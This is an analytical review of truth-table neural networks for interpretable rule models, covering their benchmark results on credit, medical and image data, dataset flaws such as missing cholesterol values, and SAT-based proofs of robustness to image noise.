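Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with eight other rule learners, though not with TT-rules. RuleFit takes candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees and gives weights to the useful ones. GOSDT searches for a provably optimal small tree. RRL uses gradient descent to train a network of ANDs and ORs, and Classy builds a rule list. Xu, Walter and Vreeken designed another of the eight, NeuRules, to learn a rule list's conditions, rules and order together.

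The table gives AUC, then complexity. For these models, complexity is the number of rules plus Boolean operators. A rule with m conditions joined by ANDs and ORs has m − 1 operators, so it adds m to the complexity. The bank dataset concerns a marketing campaign, and the housing task here is to predict whether prices are in the upper or lower half.

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | Some other rule learners | TabM |
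|---|---|---|---|
| Card default | 0.792; 128 | RRL 0.745; 100. GOSDT 0.701; 6 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.792; 54 | GLRM 0.685; 56 | 0.733 |
| Adult | 0.915; 152 | RRL 0.896; 307 | 0.923 |
| Compas | 0.730; 9 | RuleFit 0.727; 31. GOSDT 0.677; 13 | 0.731 |
| Bank marketing | 0.910; 112 | RuleFit 0.896; 58. GLRM 0.893; 38 | 0.935 |
| California Housing, two classes | 0.931; 62 | RuleFit 0.926; 131. GLRM 0.921; 108 | 0.967 |
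| Road safety | 0.776; 236 | Classy 0.844; 1,348. RRL 0.829; 119 | 0.885 |

The most impressive result is on Compas, where TT-Sparse uses nine conditions to predict reoffending as well as TabM does, and slightly better than RuleFit does with 31. The data apparently contain little that a more complicated model could use. On card default, TT-Sparse also matches TabM and beats RuleFit, which reached 0.780. But it uses 128 conditions there, well over the limit of about 50 that Soegeng's team thinks a person can follow.

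TT-Sparse's lead of 0.059 over TabM on German credit could easily be due to chance. The dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and the standard errors are 0.04 for TT-Sparse and 0.03 for TabM. GLRM trails TT-Sparse by 0.107, a gap less likely to be due to chance.

TT-Sparse does not always offer the best trade-off. On bank marketing, GLRM uses about a third as many conditions with an AUC only 0.017 lower, so some banks might prefer it. On road safety, RRL is more accurate than TT-Sparse and half as complex. Classy is more accurate still, but its 1,348 conditions would be too many to read. Soegeng and colleagues acknowledge that road safety is one of three two-class datasets on which TT-Sparse does not improve on existing trade-offs.

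The two generations of truth-table networks can be compared only indirectly. Adult is the best dataset for this because both teams used all 48,842 people. AUC rose from 0.906 for the large TT-rules model to 0.915 for TT-Sparse, while complexity fell from 22,896 to 152. This is a large improvement even if the first complexity figure is inflated. GLRM had already reached an AUC of 0.904 in 2023, and its accuracy of 0.852 came with a complexity of only 23. The splits differ, but TT-Sparse seems to gain about 0.01 in AUC over GLRM while using roughly six times as many conditions.

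### Who ran the comparison

Soegeng and colleagues disclose that TT-Sparse is the core technology in their company Implicant's product. They also chose the datasets, the competing methods and the settings to try for each competing method, though this does not make the results wrong.

Those settings allowed more tuning for some methods than for others. The TT-Sparse search covered three values for bits per column, five for the number of nodes and three for temperature, or 45 combinations. RuleFit had 20 combinations, and GLRM, which had offered the better trade-off in 2023, had three. Three may have been too few, given GLRM's poor result on house prices, although some methods need less tuning than others and more combinations do not always produce a better model.

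The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a wider search. As of December 2026, no group outside Soegeng's team seems to have published a test of TT-Sparse. The most useful test would compare it with a carefully tuned GLRM on data that the team did not select.

### Pretrained models for tables

Soegeng and colleagues describe TabM as the state of the art among models that are not pretrained. It is a strong baseline, but not always the most accurate model. On the industrial datasets in *TabM* (2024), XGBoost had a lower error than one version of TabM on Russian house prices (0.242 against 0.247), and a plain neural network scored higher on shopping offers (0.599 against 0.595).

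The comparison leaves out pretrained tabular models, which have since become the strongest predictors on many standard benchmarks. Developers train these models on large numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. The user then supplies past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and the model predicts the new cases' outcomes without changing its weights.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods of predicting loan defaults across 14 datasets. Two pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without tuning, and their lead was largest when data was scarce or defaults were rare. Lenders often face these conditions, for example when they launch a new type of loan.

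Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, reports further progress in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). On 96 per cent of the test splits in TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets, the strongest version beat the best model without pretraining. The lead is less secure when the test cases come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data. On BeyondArena, which includes such tests, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on later periods, new groups and tables with more than 100,000 rows. On smaller tables, the standard version matched the best rivals even for later periods and new groups. Tests on later periods are closer to a lender's situation than random splits are, because a lender always predicts the future from the past.

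Since TT-Sparse already trails TabM on most datasets, a comparison with pretrained models would probably show a larger loss of accuracy. The gap may be small on data like Compas, where nine conditions do as well as TabM. On other datasets, the comparison would show how much accuracy a lender gives up by insisting on exact rules. Baesens and colleagues note that logistic models remain an important reference for regulators and banks, partly because regulations require explainability. A pretrained model has no short formula that an applicant or regulator could check, so a lender might reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in return for rules.

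### Reading a model of income

Benamira and colleagues use one small TT-rules model of the Adult data to illustrate what a reader can learn from exact rules. The model is 83.6 per cent accurate. Always predicting an income of $50,000 or less would be right for 76.1 per cent of people, and a random forest reached 85.1 per cent on the same test set.

The example is much smaller than the compact models in the comparison above, which average 130 rules on Adult. Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023) advertise it as "5 rules – 84% Acc" in their conference slides for *Neural Network-Based Rule Model With Truth Tables*. Only four of those rules came from the network. The researchers wrote the fifth by hand, and this rule and changes to the existing ones together raised accuracy to 84.6 per cent.

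The model predicts an income above $50,000 if the rules' points add up to more than zero.

1. The first rule adds a point for more than 11 years of education, or for sufficiently large investment gains or losses.
2. The second appears to add a point if the person is married or has the feature "Job is School Prof", and to subtract a point otherwise.
3. The third subtracts a point from people born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua.
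4. The fourth subtracts a point from some people, depending on their investments, education and whether they work more than 45 hours a week.
5. The handwritten rule subtracts a point from some people, depending on their age, whether they are machinists, helpers or farmers, and a "statistical weight".

Benamira and colleagues conclude from the third rule that the model is heavily biased towards the United States and would probably perform poorly in South America. The table shows how this rule affects a person who gets a point from the second rule, before the researchers added the fifth rule.

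| First rule | Fourth rule | Total if born elsewhere | Total if born in one of the three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (above $50,000) | 0 (not above) |
| +1 | 0 | 2 (above) | 1 (above) |
| 0 | −1 | 0 (not above) | −1 (not above) |
| +1 | −1 | 1 (above) | 0 (not above) |

Birthplace alone changes the prediction in two of the four rows, though some rows may never occur because the first and fourth rules share several features. A reader can work this out from the rules without any data, but not from the network's weights.

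The rule also shows how the model would fail in other countries. In Peru, nearly everyone would lose a point, so the rule would no longer separate people and would only make a high-income prediction harder to reach. In Brazil, hardly anyone would lose a point, but the model might still do badly for other reasons, such as because few people reach the $50,000 threshold.

The second rule probably affects more people than the third, although Benamira's team does not discuss its effect. If this rule subtracts a point, the total cannot be positive, because only the first rule can add one back. The model would therefore never predict a high income for an unmarried person without the "School Prof" feature, whatever their education, working hours or investments. About half the people in the dataset are unmarried. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status or national origin, so a lender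 using this model to estimate income would need to know about both rules.

Exact rules can still mislead if their labels are wrong. For "school professor", the network almost certainly used Adult's "Prof-school", an education level meaning a professional degree such as law or medicine. Adult has no occupation called "school professor". The first rule's thresholds are also unclear. The text gives $4,200 for gains and $228 for losses, while the diagram gives $12,000 and $258, perhaps because it shows the rule after editing. The "statistical weight" in the handwritten rule is a survey estimate of how many people each respondent represents. A new applicant has no such number, so nobody could apply that part of the rule outside the survey.

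Benamira and colleagues did not test the model on data from another country, so its failure there is only a prediction. They also do not report how many people the birthplace rule affects, whether the model makes more mistakes about them, or how accuracy would change without the rule. Measuring each of these would take only a few lines of code, since a program can delete the rule and rerun the model.

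Deleting the rule might not remove the bias, because education, occupation and working hours can all differ by birthplace. The remaining rules could still treat migrants differently without mentioning birthplace. An auditor has to compare the model's errors across groups of real people to find such effects. Compas is the obvious dataset for this, because a ProPublica investigation into racial differences in a risk score's errors made it famous. Neither the TT-rules paper nor the TT-Sparse paper reports error rates by race.

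## Results on health and gene-expression data

Benamira and colleagues also tested TT-rules on medical data in their 2023 healthcare paper and reported the following averages over five splits. The lung cancer figure is a root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | TT-rules | Linear model | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, US hospitals | accuracy | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.603 |
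| Breast cancer | AUC | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Melanoma | AUC (but see below) | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.729 | 0.725 |
| Lung cancer | error | 0.029 | 0.092 | 0.42 | 0.028 |

The paper's text is more favourable to TT-rules than this table. It says TT-rules "outperforms the others" on Diabetes and breast cancer, but on Diabetes this is true only among the interpretable methods. XGBoost and neural networks did better, as the next sentence of the paper notes. The text also says TT-rules beat all other methods on the two gene datasets, but the neural network had a slightly lower error on lung cancer. TT-rules did lead on breast cancer and melanoma, beating a linear model by 0.001 and 0.002 respectively.

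### Hospital readmissions

The Diabetes dataset covers about 100,000 hospital stays by diabetic patients. The task is to predict whether a patient returns within 30 days, later or not at all. About 54 per cent did not return, so always predicting that outcome would give an accuracy of 0.54. TT-rules improves on that by only about 4.5 percentage points and the neural network by about 6.5, so the dataset is hard for every method.

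The 0.584 accuracy came from a large model with unshortened rules. The smaller model, whose rules Benamira and colleagues shortened to about 15,000 conditions, was less accurate (0.565) than a single decision tree (0.572) or the linear model, so a hospital would have had no reason to choose it on this dataset.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts early readmissions, which hospitals most want to prevent. Only about 11 per cent of the stays led to an early readmission, so a model could reach 58 per cent accuracy without ever predicting one.

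### Breast cancer

The Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset has 699 cell samples, each with nine features, such as clump thickness, that a pathologist scored from 1 to 10. The model predicts whether a sample is malignant. Nearly every method does well on this task. The sampling error of an AUC this high on 699 samples is about 0.005, so a lead of 0.001 over logistic regression is too small to show that one method is better.

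The example model with 24 rules is not the one in the table. It reached an AUC of 0.993 on one test set, while 0.986 is an average over five splits. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Benamira and colleagues print one of its rules in full:

(bland chromatin = 10) OR (bare nuclei = 8 AND mitoses ≠ 3) OR (bare nuclei ≠ 8 AND clump thickness ≠ 4).

For a sample with a chromatin score below 10 and a bare-nuclei score other than 8, the rule depends only on whether clump thickness is exactly 4. Samples with a thickness of 3 or 5 get the same answer, and those with a thickness of 4 get the opposite one. This has no obvious medical explanation. The network could learn this condition because the researchers used one-hot coding for the scores. With thermometer coding, a rule could single out one score only by combining two conditions, such as "above 3" and "not above 4".

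The other 23 rules may compensate for this one, so the model can be accurate even if the rule makes no sense alone. But a pathologist who read the rule would have to ignore it or evaluate it together with all the others. A model can therefore be exact and short, with an AUC of 0.993, without resembling how a pathologist reasons.

### Gene activity in tumours

The melanoma and lung datasets contain measurements of gene expression, although Benamira's team calls them "DNA datasets". Cells copy active genes into RNA, and RNA sequencing counts the copies to estimate how active each gene is. A person's cells have nearly the same DNA, but gene activity differs greatly between types such as skin and immune cells. The results table lists all 23,689 melanoma features and all 20,530 lung features as binary, so a literal presumably means that a gene is active or inactive, not that a patient carries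 a mutation.

Benamira and colleagues trained on cells from head and neck tumours and tested on cells from melanomas, which are skin tumours. The task is presumably to recognise cancerous cells. This test is harder than a random split because a rule that works only for head and neck tumours would fail on melanomas.

The two 2023 papers label the melanoma score differently. The healthcare paper lists 0.835 as an AUC, while the main TT-rules paper lists 83.48 per cent as accuracy, against 83.33 per cent for the linear model. These are evidently the same results, so one label must be wrong. A model with no useful information has an AUC of 0.5, but its accuracy can be as high as the share of the larger class. In the published melanoma data, about 72 per cent of the cells with a known type are not cancerous. If the scores are accuracies, the neural network (0.725) and the random forest (0.729)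 did hardly better than labelling every cell non-cancerous, and only TT-rules and the linear model learned something that carried over to melanoma. If they are AUCs, all four models learned something useful.

Under either label, TT-rules and the linear model are practically tied. If the scores are accuracies, they differ by about seven cells in 4,500. The cells came from only 19 patients, and cells from the same tumour resemble each other, so the test provides much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cells would.

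TT-rules has a clearer advantage over the linear model on lung cancer, where its error is less than a third as large. These data come from the Cancer Genome Atlas, which measured whole tissue samples, although the main TT-rules paper calls the task a single-cell problem. The random forest's error of 0.42 is suspicious. A forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so it rarely does much worse than always predicting the overall average. If 0.42 is correct, the outcomes must vary by roughly that much, and the linear model already accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. The figure may be a misprint for 0.042, since it seems more natural for the forest to fall between the linear model and TT-rules.

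Benamira and colleagues present the gene models as a form of feature selection because 20,530 lung features became 1,064 rules and 23,689 melanoma features became 9,472 rules, but the number of rules doesn't show how many genes they use. Each melanoma filter takes eight genes as input, so 9,472 rules could have up to 75,776 gene inputs, more than three times the number of genes in the data. The rules might therefore still use nearly all the genes. To show that the method selects genes, the researchers would have to count the distinct genes that remain in the rules.

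The lung model, with 1,064 rules, is a larger reduction but still far too long for a doctor to read. For melanoma, the linear model scores nearly the same with one weight per gene. If the average melanoma rule has three literals, the rule set has about 28,000 literals, which is more than the number of weights in the linear model. Training on more than 20,000 features was still an achievement in 2023, since the rival rule learners the team tried failed to converge.

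### Two small clinical datasets

The newer TT-Sparse models are short enough to read. Soegeng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.931 with a complexity of 11 on the Heart dataset of 918 patients. They report an AUC of 0.821 with a complexity of 14 on the Pima diabetes dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage. Both scores are higher than TabM's, but the test sets are small.

A fifth of the Pima data contains about 54 women with diabetes and 100 without, so the AUC is based on 5,400 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. These pairs are far from independent, because one badly ranked woman with diabetes affects 100 of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula from 1982 allows for this. With an AUC of A, p sick patients and q healthy ones, the standard error (SE) is approximately

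SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (q − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / pq,

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random sick patients both rank above one healthy patient, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one sick patient ranks above two healthy ones. For Pima, the three terms in the brackets are 0.15, 1.18 and 6.56. Dividing their sum by 5,400 and taking the square root gives 0.038.

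| | Heart | Pima |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients, sick and healthy | 102 and 82 | 54 and 100 |
| TT-Sparse: AUC; complexity | 0.931; 11 | 0.821; 14 |
| Approximate standard error of that AUC | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Approximate 95% range | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| TabM: AUC | 0.924 | 0.796 |
| GLRM: AUC; complexity | 0.915; 39 | 0.780; 87 |

TT-Sparse leads TabM by 0.007 on Heart and 0.025 on Pima, both less than one standard error. Comparing the models on the same patients is somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply, because models tend to misjudge the same people, but the data are still not enough to establish which model ranks patients better. The difference in complexity between TT-Sparse and GLRM is more convincing.

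Soegeng's team reports standard errors about half as large, 0.01 for Heart and 0.02 for Pima. The team chose the test patients with a fixed random seed, so all five runs apparently used the same patients. If so, the standard errors measure how much the results vary when the model is retrained, but not how much the score would change with other test patients.

The complexity of 11 is also uncertain. Its printed standard error is 15, which is impossible if 11 is the average of the five runs. The standard error of an average of positive numbers cannot exceed the average. The 15 may be a standard deviation, in which case at least one run must have produced a much longer rule set.

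### When a missing test looks like low cholesterol

The heart-disease model that Soegeng and colleagues print, discussed earlier for its weights, contains a condition that raises the predicted risk for patients whose cholesterol is below 167.63 and whose chest pain is neither typical nor atypical angina. This is strange because doctors usually regard high cholesterol as the danger.

The likely explanation is missing data. The public dataset combines records from several hospitals, and 172 of its 918 patients have a recorded cholesterol of 0, which is physiologically impossible and stands for a missing value. Most of these patients had heart disease. Unless Soegeng's team replaced the zeros, the condition "cholesterol below 167.63" mainly identifies patients whose cholesterol values are missing.

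For a patient with no chest pain, no exercise angina, an upward ST slope, ST depression of 1, a maximum heart rate of 130 and a cholesterol of 240, only the bias applies, so the total is −1.04 and the predicted probability of disease is 0.26. If the cholesterol result is missing and the program stores a 0, the fourth rule adds 1.40 and the probability rises to 0.59. A missing result may really have been a sign of disease in the hospitals that supplied the data, but elsewhere it may only mean that a laboratory was slow.

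Exact rules are useful here because a reader can find the problem in a few minutes and trace its effect on any patient's prediction. The AUC does not reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and their records contain the same zeros. The Pima data have a similar defect, with insulin recorded as 0 for nearly half the women.

### Rules learned from a larger model

The pretrained tabular models described in the previous section suit small medical datasets. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of a large pretrained model of this kind (the teacher). *Leveraging Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Soegeng, Guérand and Peyrin, 2025) studies how to distill foundation models into interpretable clinical predictors. The paper was written for XAI4Science, a workshop at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The workshop had at least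 two reviewers for each submission but published no proceedings.

If the student is a truth-table network, its rules describe the student exactly but only approximate the teacher. They can therefore explain the student's predictions but cannot justify the teacher's decisions.

*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tests distillation from six teachers into four families of student on 19 healthcare datasets. The students kept at least 90 per cent of the teacher's AUC. This percentage overstates how much of the teacher's performance is preserved, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the teacher's AUC is 0.90, a student that keeps 90 per cent of it scores 0.81, which is 0.31 above guessing, compared with 0.40 for the teacher.

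When distilling from these teachers, it also matters which past cases the teacher uses to label a patient. If they include that same patient, the teacher can copy the recorded outcome, and the student learns little from the teacher's own predictions. Tanna and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data into parts and having the teacher label each part using only the others.

A student model can match its teacher much more closely. *From Black Box to Bedside* describes neural networks that recommend sepsis treatments and shallow decision trees that imitate them with a fidelity of at least 0.998. The networks learned from past intensive-care records. Training them partly to copy clinicians' actions raised their agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906. Neither fidelity nor agreement with clinicians measures whether patients would do better if doctors followed the trees.

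### No reported use in clinics

*Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu's review of 97 studies of explainable AI in medicine, distinguishes several kinds of evidence, including expert review of the explanations, effects on decisions and integration into clinical work. The 2023 healthcare paper and the TT-Sparse paper report none of these. Benamira's team ended its 2023 talk by asking for collaborators on new medical datasets. Soegeng's team says its company deploys TT-Sparse commercially but names no hospital or medical product.

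The two papers also report no external validation, that is, no test of the finished model on patients from another hospital. The melanoma experiment comes closest because its test cells came from different patients with a different cancer. But it classified cells from research samples, so it provides little evidence about how well the model would diagnose patients.

External validation would also test whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which an AUC does not measure. In the Heart data, 508 of 918 patients, or 55 per cent, have heart disease. Suppose a general practice uses the model where only 5 per cent of patients have it. Even if the disease looks the same in both groups, the correction used earlier for card defaults would lower every total by about 3.16. The predicted probability for the patient in the earlier example would then fall from 0.74 to 0.11. A doctor who relied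 on the uncorrected figure could send many healthy people for unnecessary tests.

Researchers could do a first check without new patients by training on some hospitals and testing on others, since the original heart records are available separately for each hospital. This would test the cholesterol rule at a hospital where missing results have a different meaning. Studying whether the rules improve doctors' decisions would be harder, because it would require comparing doctors who see the rules with doctors who see only a prediction or have no model.

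## Results on images: accuracy, circuit size and proofs of robustness

Rules about pixels are much harder to interpret than rules about a patient's cholesterol or a loan applicant's past defaults, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. Image networks still convert exactly into logic, which helps engineers build fast circuits and lets a program prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the answer. Benamira and colleagues measured accuracy, circuit size and robustness mostly on different networks, so no single network achieved all of their best results.

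### Accuracy and fan-in

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats and trucks, so random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. In their 2024 paper, Benamira and colleagues trained networks with six different fan-ins on this dataset.

| Inputs n | Rows in each table | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 77.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 81.2% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 84.3% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 86.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87.8% |
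| 24 | 16,777,216 | 89.1% |

Each step adds four inputs and makes the tables 16 times as long, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 3.7 percentage points at the first step to 1.3 at the last. The networks with 20 and 24 inputs exceed the paper's limit of 16.

All six networks begin with an ordinary convolution, whose real-valued weights are not part of any truth table. A network with 12-input filters reached 70.75 per cent accuracy without this layer, less than the 4-input network in the table, while a similar network with the layer reached 84.63 per cent. The layer seems to add about 14 points, more than the gain from increasing the filter inputs from 4 to 24, although the two networks also differ in size.

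ImageNet is a much harder test, with photographs in 1,000 categories. A truth-table network with 16 inputs per filter put the right category first for 41.6 per cent of images and among its top five for 65.1 per cent. On the same two measures, the first binary neural network tested on ImageNet had scored 27.9 and 50.4 per cent, and XNOR-Net, another early binary network, had scored 44.2 and 69.2 per cent. Benamira's team acknowledges that later binary networks reached 70 to 75 per cent, so truth-table networks were far behind by 2024.

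The first version of Benamira and colleagues' preprint, from August 2022, reported a higher ImageNet accuracy of 45.9 per cent, which would have beaten XNOR-Net. But the network's filters had 48 inputs, so each truth table would have 2⁴⁸ rows, or about 280 trillion. At 65,536 rows per millisecond, filling one table would take 50 days, and storing it would take 35 terabytes. Converting that network by enumeration is impractical, so 41.6 per cent is the better measure of what truth-table filters achieved.

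### What a literal means in a picture

In the networks without a real-valued layer, each literal is a thresholded pixel, such as "the brightness at row 12, column 7 is above 0.4". In a colour photograph, it refers to one colour at one position. A formula over neighbouring pixels can still describe something recognisable. For example, a filter that returns 1 when the top row of its patch is dark and the middle row is bright detects the upper edge of a pen stroke. This rule has a separate weight for each class at each position. A reader might learn that an upper edge at row 12 counts slightly in favour of a 3 and against a 7, but would need hundreds of such facts to understand one prediction.

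In the more accurate networks, a literal stands for whether a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold. If the first layer has a 3×3 kernel over three colours, each sum has 27 weights. With 256 levels per colour value, the patch has 2²¹⁶ possible inputs, far too many to list. The formulas after this layer are exact, but no rule explains the first-layer outputs they use as variables. A person could examine the 27 weights, as with any other convolution filter, but the conversion was meant to make that unnecessary.

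### Counting gates

A Boolean formula translates directly into a circuit of two-input gates, such as AND, OR and XOR, so the number of gates measures how compact a network is. Benamira's team compared TTnet with the two-input logic gate networks that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022. These networks had no convolution, so they could not reuse what they had learned in one part of an image in other parts.

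| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logic gates, small | 97.69% | 48,000 |
| MNIST | TTnet, n = 6, small | 97.44% | 34,000 |
| MNIST | Logic gates, large | 98.47% | 384,000 |
| MNIST | TTnet, n = 6, large | 98.32% | 188,000 |
| MNIST | FINN, a binary network | 98.40% | 5.28 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Logic gates, small | 51.27% | 48,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logic gates, medium | 57.39% | 512,000 |
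| CIFAR-10 | TTnet, n = 6 | 50.10% | 565,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logic gates, largest | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| CIFAR-10 | TTnet, n = 12 | 70.75% | 189 million |
| CIFAR-10 | TTnet, n = 12, real-valued first layer | 84.63% | 1.2 billion |

On MNIST, the large TTnet has nearly the same accuracy as FINN and a smaller circuit, but the difference in size is less than twofold when TTnet's final layer is counted. The count of 188,000 gates leaves that layer out, which makes the circuit appear 28 times smaller than FINN's. The final layer adds 360,000 gates to the small TTnet and 2.9 million to the large one, where it accounts for 94 per cent of the total of about 3.1 million.

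The final layer is so large because it has a weight for every pair of rule and class. One of the team's MNIST networks computes ten digit scores from 1,600 rule outputs, which takes 16,000 weights, and the circuit has to add them up. Benamira and colleagues left out this layer because Petersen's team had done the same. But a logic gate network finishes by counting how many outputs in each class's group are 1, without any weights, so the omission probably favours TTnet.

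On CIFAR-10, the logic gate networks are better at small sizes. The smallest, with 48,000 gates, is slightly more accurate than a TTnet with 565,000. But enlarging them soon helps little, as going from 1.28 to 5.12 million gates raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. TTnet could grow further, but its gate count rises steeply. Raising the fan-in from 6 to 12 increases the maximum size of a formula from 192 gates to 24,576, and it made the whole circuit more than 300 times larger.

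Some of this growth was avoidable. In the February 2023 revision of their preprint, Benamira and colleagues needed about 6 billion gates to reach 70.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. A year later they reached a slightly higher accuracy with 189 million, about a thirtieth as many. TTnet's 70.75 per cent network trained in less than an hour on one graphics card, while the largest logic gate network took 90 hours on a comparable card. The version with a real-valued first layer took 20 hours.

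Later in 2024, Petersen and colleagues improved on these results with *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, in which small trees of logic gates slide across the image. Their network reached 86.29 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. It was more accurate than TTnet's 1.2-billion-gate network and used about a twentieth of the gates, so TTnet no longer offered the best trade-off between accuracy and circuit size. A three-level tree of two-input gates has at most eight inputs, so its truth table has at most 256 rows. TTnet is therefore not the only network whose convolution filters convert exactly into small truth tables.

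### An exact circuit is not a readable rule set

The larger MNIST network has 188,000 gates, not counting its final layer. A person reading one gate per second for eight hours a day would need six and a half days to read them, and 18 years to read the 189 million gates of the CIFAR-10 network. Benamira and colleagues needed only 71 gates for a tabular dataset of breast-cancer patients, where the literals are medical facts.

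Smaller image networks are not much easier to follow. The smallest MNIST network in the robustness experiments has the 768 nested rules described earlier. At the lower noise level, it classified 94.3 per cent of the first 1,000 test images correctly and was provably robust on 84.8 per cent. The largest of the three MNIST networks was more accurate but has 8,112 rules and 81,120 weights in its final layer.

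A person could still trace a single prediction through the circuit gate by gate and get the same answer as the network. The trace would show which rules held and how many points each digit received, but it would be much too long to serve as an explanation. A program, however, can search a circuit of this size.

### How a solver looks for an attack

Neural networks can change their answer when someone alters an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. To rule this out, Benamira and colleagues specify how much noise an attacker may add, then use a SAT solver to search for noise within that limit that changes the network's answer. A SAT solver takes a formula in CNF and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

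In these experiments, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The values of ε are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The program cannot list every altered image, but the network receives only thresholded pixels, so it is enough to check which bits the attacker could flip.

An example in the August 2022 version of Benamira and colleagues' preprint starts with a patch whose normalised pixel values are 1, −0.05, −1 and −2. A pixel becomes 1 if its value is above zero, and noise can change each value by up to 0.1.

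| Pixel | Lowest value | Highest value | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 |
| x₁ | −0.15 | 0.05 | unknown |
| x₂ | −1.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| x₃ | −2.10 | −1.90 | 0 |

Only x₁ can cross the threshold, so the program replaces it with an unknown bit U. The filter x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) outputs y₁ = 1 whatever U is, because x₀ is 1. The filter x₁ AND NOT x₃ outputs y₂ = U.

Suppose the final layer gives class 0 a score of y₁, class 1 a score of y₂ − y₁ and class 2 a score of 2y₂. In the original image U is 0, so the scores are 1, −1 and 0, and the network correctly predicts class 0. The program uses the solver to determine whether either of the other classes can score higher than class 0. Class 1 can't, because its score is at most 0, but class 2 scores 2 if U is 1. The solver returns U = 1, and the program can check this by raising the second pixel by 0.1 and running the network on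 the altered image.

With only one unknown bit, a program could simply try both values. With 100 unknown bits there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the solver has to work from a formula. For each filter, this formula must state that its output y equals the filter's own formula. The truth table makes this easy because Quine–McCluskey can supply both the DNF and the CNF. Suppose x₀ is 0 and the solver does not know x₂ and x₃. The filter x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) then becomes x₂ AND NOT x₃, and the program writes three clauses:

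(y OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT y OR x₂) AND (NOT y OR NOT x₃).

The first clause comes from the DNF and forces y to be 1 whenever the filter's formula is true. The other two come from the CNF and allow y to be 1 only when the formula is true. Negating a DNF term gives a clause, as does adding NOT y to a CNF clause.

The program can prepare these clauses for each filter in advance. Every input is 0, 1 or unknown, so a filter with n inputs has 3ⁿ cases. Nine inputs give 19,683 cases, but 16 give more than 43 million, so the best fan-in is smaller for proofs than for accuracy. The robustness networks have at most nine inputs per filter. When the program checks an image, it looks up the case for each patch. Outputs that remain unknown become inputs to the next layer.

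The search is exact because it tracks each unknown bit by name throughout the network. If one filter returns U and another returns NOT U, they can never both return 1. A faster method that recorded each output only as "0 or 1" would allow that combination and might report an attack that no image could produce.

### Rounding pixels and weights

Benamira and colleagues round the pixels to coarse steps before thresholding them. For MNIST the step is 0.61, just over twice the largest noise level of 0.3. If the program rounds to the nearest step, the lowest boundary is at 0.305, so the noise can't push a completely black pixel over it. About four fifths of MNIST pixels are completely black, so the solver has far fewer unknown bits to consider than you would expect from the noise level. The defence is legitimate because the rounding is part of the network, but it works well only on images with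 large areas of pure black. In a photograph, many more pixels have intermediate values close to a threshold.

The final layer adds up weights, so it needs different treatment. The program folds the layer's normalisation into its weights, multiplies the results by 100 and rounds them down to whole numbers. A weight of 0.376 becomes 37, and −0.376 becomes −38. The proof applies to this rounded layer. The original network could behave differently on an image where two classes are almost tied, so a user who needs the guarantee would need to run the rounded version.

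### How many images are provably robust

Verified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and provably robust, is harder to interpret than ordinary accuracy. A network that classified every CIFAR-10 image as a cat would be perfectly robust, but its ordinary and verified accuracy would both be 10 per cent.

Researchers had already used SAT solvers on binary neural networks. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, looked for network designs that suit these solvers. Jia and Rinard (2020) wrote a solver specifically for binary networks. Benamira and colleagues (2024) used their training method with a general-purpose solver, MiniCard, which handles sums as well as clauses. The table gives the 2024 results, with the average time per image.

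| Dataset and noise | Network | Natural accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TTnet | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 s |
| | Jia and Rinard | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.112 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TTnet | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 s |
| | Jia and Rinard | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.118 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TTnet | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s |
| | Jia and Rinard | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.175 s |
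| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TTnet | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s |
| | Jia and Rinard | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.178 s |

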